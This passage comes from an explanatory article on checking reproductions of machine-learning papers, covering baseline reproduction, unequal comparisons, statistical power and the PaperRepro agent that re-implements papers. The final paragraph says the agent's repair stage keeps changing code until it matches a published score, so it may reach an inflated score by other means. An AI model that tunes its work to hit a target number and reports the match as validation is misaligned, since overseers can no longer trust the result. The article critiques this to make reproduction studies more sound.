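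Some omissions are accidental. In *Supervision, Not Architecture*, Sharma (2026) studied networks that find distinctive points in photographs and match them between views. One version replaced the attention blocks of a pretrained Transformer with deformable attention blocks. The code for loading pretrained weights relied on the old block structure, so it also skipped layers that had not changed, and the whole network started from random values. This resembles the loading fault in the seizure-detection study, but Sharma noticed it. The paper's conclusions are based on a second version, which kept the pretrained network and added deformable attention after it.

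### Checking a re-implementation

The most direct check is to reproduce the original result before changing anything. Sharma retrained R2D2, the convolutional baseline, and got a matching accuracy of 0.304 at a one-pixel tolerance, compared with 0.321 for the published model. At looser tolerances the two agreed to within a point, and Sharma considers this close enough.

Whether the retrained baseline is close enough to the published one depends on the size of the difference under study. The first Transformer version scored 0.282, which is 0.022 behind the retrained baseline and 0.039 behind the published one, nearly double the margin. If it had scored 0.310, it would have been ahead of the retrained baseline but still behind the published one.

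A comparison can be unequal even when the reproduction succeeds. Sharma's Transformers trained with an extra loss term that the R2D2 baseline lacked. Removing it from one Transformer version lowered its score on a camera-position test from 20.9 to 18.7, so the term probably helped the Transformers. They still lost to the baseline, and their probable advantage makes that result more convincing.

Researchers can also test a competing method under its own conditions. Nauen and colleagues did this with BorLan, an earlier method that also uses text to guide an image network. The table shows accuracy in percent for a small vision Transformer on ImageNet.

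| Augmentation | BorLan | TextTeacher | TextTeacher's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| BorLan's own | 68.3 | 71.2 | 2.9 |
| BorLan's own plus CutMix | 75.3 | 75.4 | 0.1 |
| The shared recipe's | 76.7 | 78.4 | 1.7 |

TextTeacher is ahead in all three rows, so the shared augmentation did not create its lead. But adding CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, made the two methods practically equal.

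When a retest finds no difference, it helps to know whether it could have found one. Intharah and colleagues added a known sideways error to the probe's movements, and reinforcement learning did not remove it. They had used the same learning procedure to compare reward functions, so they conclude that a null result for a reward function provides little information. For the programs that outline organs, they calculated that their test could reliably detect only differences of about 2.1 mm or more, which is most of the 2.9 mm by which the guide with their own U-Net improved on the starting position.

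Asking a method's inventors to review the code could catch many of the omissions described above. They have a strong reason to look for mistakes that hurt their method's results, and would probably notice a missing mixing step or a different bias. In the T5 study, all the inventors who replied approved the code. But they approved only the code, and a correct implementation may still do badly with an unsuitable training recipe.

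Publishing the complete search results, not just the best score, helps readers judge the tuning. For example, readers can see from the published tables that six LoRA variants did best at the highest learning rate tested, so they might have improved further at a higher one.

Testing several backbones shows whether a gain is specific to one of them. Nauen and colleagues tested TextTeacher on 15 networks and found gains of 0.1 to 2.7 points, with a median of 1.0. The largest gain is also the least certain, because that network's baseline scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across three seeds.

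Their results also support testing several training recipes. ViT-S and DeiT-S are essentially the same small network trained in two ways, and ViT-B and DeiT-B are likewise a larger network trained in two ways.

| Network | Recipe | Without TextTeacher | With TextTeacher | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | General | 79.1 | 80.5 | 1.4 |
| Small | DeiT | 80.1 | 80.2 | 0.1 |
| Base | General | 77.6 | 79.3 | 1.7 |
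| Base | DeiT | 81.9 | 82.3 | 0.4 |

For both networks, most of TextTeacher's gain disappears with the DeiT recipe, which gives the better baseline. Switching the base network to that recipe adds 4.3 points, more than twice what TextTeacher adds under the general recipe. A reader who saw only the general recipe's results would overestimate how much the method helps.

### AI agents that re-implement papers

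Writing and debugging the code takes up much of the work in a retest, and AI agents can now do part of it. In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented PaperRepro, an agent system that reads a paper and writes a program to reproduce it. In March 2026 they reported results on 40 recent papers about recommender systems, time series and graph learning. They compared the scores of the agent's code with those of the official code and defined the performance gap as

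gap = |official score − agent's score| / the larger of the two

The table gives the average gap, in percent, for some of the ten tasks. Code that doesn't run counts as a gap of 100%. All the systems in the comparison used the same language model, Claude Opus 4.5.

| Task | AutoReproduce, the next-best system | PaperRepro |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term forecasting | 31.9 | 3.3 |
| Recommending the next item in a sequence | 34.8 | 3.4 |
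| General recommendation | 28.3 | 8.8 |
| Learning the structure of a graph | 39.8 | 17.9 |
| Recommendation from images and text | 36.4 | 20.2 |
| Anomaly detection in time series | 40.1 | 25.4 |
| Average of all ten tasks | 34.7 | 10.0 |

A gap of 10% is impressive for automatically written code, but too large for most retests. Suppose a method's official code scores 0.80 and a baseline scores 0.76. A re-implementation with a 10% gap could score 0.72, making the method wrongly appear worse than the baseline. Even the 3% gap on the best tasks is as large as many of the gains being retested. Claude Opus 4.5 dates from 2025, so a newer model might do better.

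Li and colleagues trace the errors to details that papers leave out. Readers are expected to know some of these from earlier work, such as how to build a standard component. Others appear only when the code runs, such as numerical instability or an unsuitable training schedule. Still others are habits that researchers in a field share but rarely write down, such as ways of preparing data and typical ranges for hyperparameters. PaperRepro looks for this information in the code of related papers, in error messages and test results, and in recurring patterns across groups of similar papers.

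Removing the stage in which the agent runs and repairs its program had the largest effect, raising the average gap on recommender papers from 10.8% to 49.6%. Removing the knowledge collected from groups of papers raised it to 36.9%. Human experts rated PaperRepro's code 8.5 out of 10 on average for completeness and faithfulness to the papers, compared with 6.2 for AutoReproduce's.

Researchers already use such tools for large comparisons. Intharah and colleagues wrote, tested and ran their ultrasound testbed with Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, using three models newer than the one in PaperRepro. This saved programming work, but they still had to train the methods, and even in a longer secondary run they trained nnU-Net for only 20 epochs.

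Two features of PaperRepro limit its use for checking published claims. More than 70% of the code in its first drafts is copied or adapted from related papers. If those papers share a mistake, such as using the test set to decide when to stop training, the new program may inherit it. The repair stage also compares the program's score with the published one and keeps changing the program until the gap is small or the budget runs out. This is a sensible way to produce a working copy when the published results are sound. But if the published score is too high, the agent may find some other way to reach it, so a match is only weak evidence that the score is correct. A match would be more informative if the published score were hidden from the agent until the code was finished.
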